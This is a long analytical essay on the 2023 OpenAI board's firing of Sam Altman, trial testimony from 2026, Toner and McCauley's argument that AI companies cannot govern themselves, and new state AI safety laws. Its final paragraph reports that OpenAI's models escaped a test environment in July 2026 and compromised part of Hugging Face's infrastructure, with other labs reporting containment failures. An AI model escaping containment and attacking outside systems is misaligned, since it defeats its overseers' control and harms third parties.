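The two executives who came to the board in October 2023, whom Toner had declined to name, were almost certainly Sutskever and Murati. Toner testified that Sutskever contacted her first and that the executives' concerns had substantially strengthened the board's own. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that she said there was "no single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight.

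The main document was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. Sutskever testified that the outside directors had asked for the memo, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether Sutskever had screenshots. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

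Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did many of the accusations. For instance, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against each other. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check the story with Lightcap, and he did not speak to Kwon about the safety review or to Diane Yoon, whom he named as present at meetings between Altman and Murati. He said it had not occurred to him to do so because he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

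He did have first-hand knowledge of one episode. He said Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". When Eddy asked whether he regarded that as lying, his lawyer objected, and he never answered. Telling two people different things may be dishonest or may be an attempt to avoid an argument, and judging which it was here would require knowing what Altman said to each of them.

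The memo also suggested people for the directors to interview. Sutskever recalled no discussion with other directors about speaking to any of them. By 2025 he regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", and he called the process that led to the firing rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had himself been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The directors had one main source for much of the memo, but they seem to have treated it as two. None of this shows that the accusations were false, and at trial Sutskever confirmed that he had written them.

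Murati's testimony was therefore unusually important, but mixed. Toner had said in 2024 that the two executives were playing down their complaints. Under oath, Murati did not retract hers. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and she agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. She said the same problems continued after he came back. However, she described her criticism as "completely management related", and she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

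A document from 30 September 2022 supports her account of how long this had been going on. In it, Murati complained that constant panic about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", and asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly rather than let her hear about them from others. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she apparently gave him this list herself. She could not have written it to justify a firing that was more than a year away. But it reads like a complaint about a disorganised and overbearing boss, and in the passages Field quotes she does not accuse him of lying.

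The directors had based much of their case on what Murati told them, but she would not support it in public. Toner found her "remarkably passive" after the firing and uninterested in telling staff that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Murati was the first person to sign the employees' letter.

### Altman's and Taylor's testimony

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes him as referring to "a breakdown of trust". His account of the firing fits earlier criticism of the board's process. He said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not go into the reasons.

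Altman's denial was about intent. A chief executive can leave directors badly informed without meaning to, and that is at least plausible for the ChatGPT launch. It is less convincing for the alleged statement about McCauley, because it is hard to see how someone could innocently invent a colleague's wish to remove another director. He could have misread something she said, but he gave no such explanation in the exchanges reporters recorded.

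Molo's cross-examination added little. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said there must have been times when he had not, but he denied lying to advance his business interests. Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. Molo spent much of the questioning listing people who had called Altman dishonest, some of them from companies he had worked at years earlier, which gave Altman few specific statements to explain. After more than ten minutes, the judge wanted Molo to move on.

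Taylor testified the same day. The reported part of his testimony concerned a February 2025 takeover bid for OpenAI by a group led by Musk's company. He said the offer surprised him because it seemed contrary to the spirit of the lawsuit (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). This testimony does not bear on Toner's allegations, and the judge's order would have stopped him from citing WilmerHale's investigation to rebut them.

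Molo produced one set of text messages that affects how far to trust Taylor's earlier reply. In them, Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed who might join a new board, including Taylor himself, during the weekend after the firing. Altman said he had needed reassurance before he would return, and that the old board made the appointments. The old board did formally make them, but Taylor, who later oversaw the inquiry into Altman's dismissal, had discussed the terms of Altman's return with him. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

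### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors found unanimously for OpenAI after about two hours of deliberation. They decided that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue, Fortune (2026) reported. This defeated his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed with them, as Field (2026) explains. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

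The jury did not decide whether Altman had been candid with the board. It did not reach the merits of Musk's complaint, which concerned what OpenAI's leaders had done with a charity's assets. A ruling for Musk would not necessarily have required a finding that Altman lied to Toner, McCauley or anyone else on the board.

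## The argument that AI companies cannot govern themselves

Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, use the firing as evidence that AI companies cannot govern themselves. They argue that if any company could have done so while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. It had a charitable mission and a nonprofit board whose job was to uphold it, but the structure "didn't work". They blame the pressure of profit incentives, which they believe self-governance "cannot reliably withstand". Because other AI companies face the same incentives, they conclude that governments must start building effective regulation now.

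Toner and McCauley say they joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could be a model for others, so they had changed their minds. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2024) had reached a similar conclusion two months before the op-ed. Writing about Musk's lawsuit, he warned policymakers that relying on corporate self-regulation of AI could be a fatal mistake.

The op-ed's argument is weakest on why the board lost. Profit incentives may have been the cause, but boards also lose because of their own mistakes.

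### Why the board lost

Toner said on The TED AI Show that employees heard early in the crisis that either Altman would return at once, with no accountability and a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. In her account, money was only one of several motives. Some employees were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer, a planned sale that would let them turn OpenAI shares into cash, while others loved their teams or feared for their jobs. McCauley testified that the board reversed course once staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the status quo. TechCrunch, reporting her testimony, notes that the firing coincided with the tender offer.

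Toner also said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, later gave an account consistent with this, saying he had felt pressure to sign the employees' letter and refused. OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the company had already reprimanded him for sending the directors a memo about poor security, and told him the memo was why he was being fired. This is one side of a dispute, and the firing came too late to explain why anyone signed the letter in November 2023.

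Finally, Toner said that Y Combinator had previously fired Altman, and that managers at his start-up, Loopt, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has said it would be wrong to say "fired". Whoever is right, this is an argument for dismissing Altman, and it does little to explain why the attempt failed.

Microsoft's role better supports the op-ed's argument. Toner testified that the company's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, 2026). The offer made the threat of a mass departure credible and gave Altman more leverage. Nadella said he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave. But internal documents show that he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers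 for a new company by 18 November, two days before the employees' letter.

Nadella also acknowledged that he had vetoed some candidates for OpenAI's new board and approved others. When Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, came up, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, replied with a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire. Nadella proposed mostly business leaders because, he testified, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." The old board formally appointed the new directors, but Microsoft, an investor with no board seat, had helped choose them, even though they were supposed to put the mission ahead of investors.

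The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* says Altman returned because of Microsoft, which it calls a "powerful investor-supplier", and "an irreplaceable labor force". This explanation involves dependence as much as greed, because the directors legally controlled the company but could not replace its staff or its main source of computing power.

The directors could have held out only by letting OpenAI fall apart. When someone warned Toner that this might happen, she replied that it "would actually be consistent with the mission". City Journal, in a hostile account, presents the remark as proof of how unaccountable the board was. The directors gave way instead. Marcus takes this as a sign of good faith, since they preferred saving the company to winning. It also means that they were unwilling to use their strongest power.

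Murati blamed the board, testifying that it "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Robertson and colleagues. Toner conceded under questioning that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers, as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Nadella could not get a clear explanation from the directors and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. In INSEAD Knowledge, writers for the business school INSEAD likewise attribute the crisis to governance mistakes or uncorrected weaknesses.

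Toner in turn blamed Murati, who did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Field reports Toner's remark that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner thought Murati could have legitimized the decision herself by speaking up.

A better-run board might well have kept Murati and some of the staff on its side, but it would still have faced a rich company ready to employ everyone who left. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the op-ed's causal claim, that commercial pressure left the directors very little room for error and they made several errors.

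It is harder to show that profit caused the lack of candour in the first place. In her September 2022 list of complaints, Murati wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100m in revenue and that, in Altman's view, "it didn't matter how we got to this number". This suggests heavy commercial pressure inside OpenAI, but it does not explain why nobody told the outside directors about ChatGPT, which the company regarded as a research project.

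### One company and one chief executive

The op-ed argues that OpenAI was the most favourable case for self-governance, so its failure counts against weaker cases too. This answers the fair objection that one company's failure proves little about the rest, but only if OpenAI's structure was well designed as well as well meant, and parts of it were not. The directors relied on Altman for most of their information, and the company relied on a single investor for much of its money and computing power. Another company could avoid some of these weaknesses. Anthropic has also given its board unusually wide discretion, according to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, though OpenAI's directors had wide discretion in 2023 and still lost their dispute with Altman.

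Self-governance at OpenAI did not fail every time. By her own account, Murati sent a new model through the company's internal safety review after Altman had told her it was unnecessary. But Toner and McCauley claim only that companies cannot "reliably" govern themselves. A single failure is enough to show that the public should not count on such arrangements, though it cannot show that a better one would fail.

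Toner's remarks about Altman's earlier jobs are another problem for the argument. If he behaved the same way at companies with quite different structures, the trouble may have been his character, and OpenAI's board might have worked under a different CEO. McCauley partly concedes this. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

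The reply is that a board exists partly to deal with a chief executive who does not keep it informed. Whatever Altman's character, a board is a weak check if it works only when the chief executive is candid. McCauley made a similar argument in her 2026 testimony, saying OpenAI's failures were a reason to embrace stronger government regulation. If "it all comes down to one CEO making those decisions" and the public good is at stake, she said, "that's very suboptimal".

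This reply is persuasive, but regulators also get most of their information from companies, so a chief executive who can mislead directors can mislead them too. Outside rules will work better than OpenAI's board did only if they give regulators other sources of information or penalize companies for deceiving them.

### The rules Toner wanted

Toner's proposals mostly address that problem. In a TED talk in Vancouver shortly before the op-ed, she said companies should have to disclose what they are building, what their systems can do and how they manage the risks. She also called for outside auditors to check this work, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", and for an incident reporting system like the one used for plane crashes, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*.

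In the interview she praised a rule in President Biden's October 2023 executive order that required companies training especially advanced systems to give the government certain information about them. The companies did not need the government's permission. She also wanted more public money for the science of measuring AI, which auditors would depend on, because researchers are "really bad" at working out how capable a system is or how two systems compare. At the trial she described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test them for safety.

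Toner did not want new rules for everything. She said that nobody needs to regulate how Spotify picks songs, and that existing laws on discrimination, banking and transport already cover many uses of AI if the agencies responsible have enough staff and the right powers. She expected people to adapt to voice-cloning scams much as they had to earlier online fraud. She also warned that policymakers could "really mess things up" if they did not understand the technology, so she thought they should listen to the companies, but also to independent groups that can point out when a company is serving itself.

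Toner testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 and explained her views in more detail the following year in a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. Under her proposal, companies would write a safety and security plan, publish it or share it with the government, and disclose the results of tests for capabilities and risks. Employees could then report a company for breaking its own plan. She preferred this to a general right to report concerns, because much of what worries AI researchers is legal and a vague standard would be hard on both employees and companies.

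This programme is modest for someone who argues that companies cannot govern themselves. She explicitly did not want the government to impose a checklist, so companies would still decide how much safety is enough. Outsiders could see those decisions and object when a company broke its promises.

### OpenAI's answer and the employees' letter

Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs regulation and said OpenAI had held talks with government officials about generative AI, The Star reported. Such general agreement commits a company to very little, and the safety measures they listed in their reply were forms of self-governance.

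OpenAI announced its new safety committee on 28 May, two days after the op-ed and on the day the interview came out. The committee's members included Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, and one of its first tasks was to evaluate and develop the company's own processes, according to Fortune (2024). This gave Altman a share in overseeing the kind of safety process that Toner said he had repeatedly misdescribed to the board. Leike had left the company earlier that month, saying that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to "shiny products".

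OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework. Rosie Campbell, a critic of OpenAI whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, conceded that its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, though she agreed that this was her "speculative opinion". But OpenAI disbanded both her team and the superalignment team in 2024.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter that made much the same argument as the op-ed. They wrote that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. Their demands, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, were that the companies drop agreements that stop people criticising a company over risks, set up an anonymous way of reaching directors and regulators, support open criticism,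 and not punish staff who disclose confidential information after other channels have failed.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that the last demand would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal secrets on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous. He had a point, although the letter said people should first try an anonymous channel to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation, once the company had set up an adequate one. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names, which fits Toner's claim that people there feared retaliation. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and would keep talking to governments and civil society.

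### Who controls OpenAI now

OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control of the company in the 2025 restructuring. Twelve former employees had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit arguing that the nonprofit should not give up control at any price. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the final plan, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Taylor testified that the nonprofit board still controls both the charity and the company, despite the charity's minority stake.

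Almost the same people oversee OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company. In May 2026 the nonprofit board had eight members, including Altman, and all of them except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, asked reporters whether the nonprofit really controls the for-profit, "Or is it vice versa?" He exaggerated when he said the company's directors have a duty to maximise profits. But the directors who fired Altman owed nothing to investors, while seven of the current eight have duties to both the nonprofit and the company.

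The parties argued in court mostly about money. Under terms agreed in 2023, the charity would have received only about $6bn of the first $275bn paid out, against $92bn for Microsoft, and then whatever remained after investors had reached their targets, which were due to grow by 20% a year from 2025. The restructuring replaced those terms with a fixed stake, now worth nearly $200bn. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that the charity had given up significant value in both deals without properly assessing what it got in return. When Microsoft's lawyer asked whether OpenAI lacked the money for any part of its mission, Schizer replied that it could have had more. But more money for the charity would not solve the problem described in the op-ed, because the directors did not lose in 2023 for lack of money.

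### What the states now require

Three states have enacted parts of Toner's programme. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which no other state required when the governor signed the bill, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

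The audits come closest to what the op-ed asked for, since they do not rely on a company's own description of its conduct. But companies still write the frameworks themselves, and none of these duties requires an official to approve a model before release. A fine of $1m is also tiny for a company valued at $852bn. If profit incentives are as strong as Toner and McCauley believe, publicity will probably have to restrain companies more than the penalties do.

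Such laws would have only partly helped the directors of 2023. The directors would have known from a published framework which reviews OpenAI had promised to carry out, and an auditor might have discovered that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the internal safety review. The laws would not have helped with the Startup Fund or with what Altman told one director about another, because those were matters between a chief executive and his board that AI safety regulators are unlikely to take on.

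In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and to European regulators, but recent assessments suggest that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI. The European duty to report is also uncertain, which is why LawAI added "If We're Lucky" to the title. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute announced serious containment failures of their own. Toner joined a panel on how policymakers should respond, hosted by LawAI and a Washington think tank.
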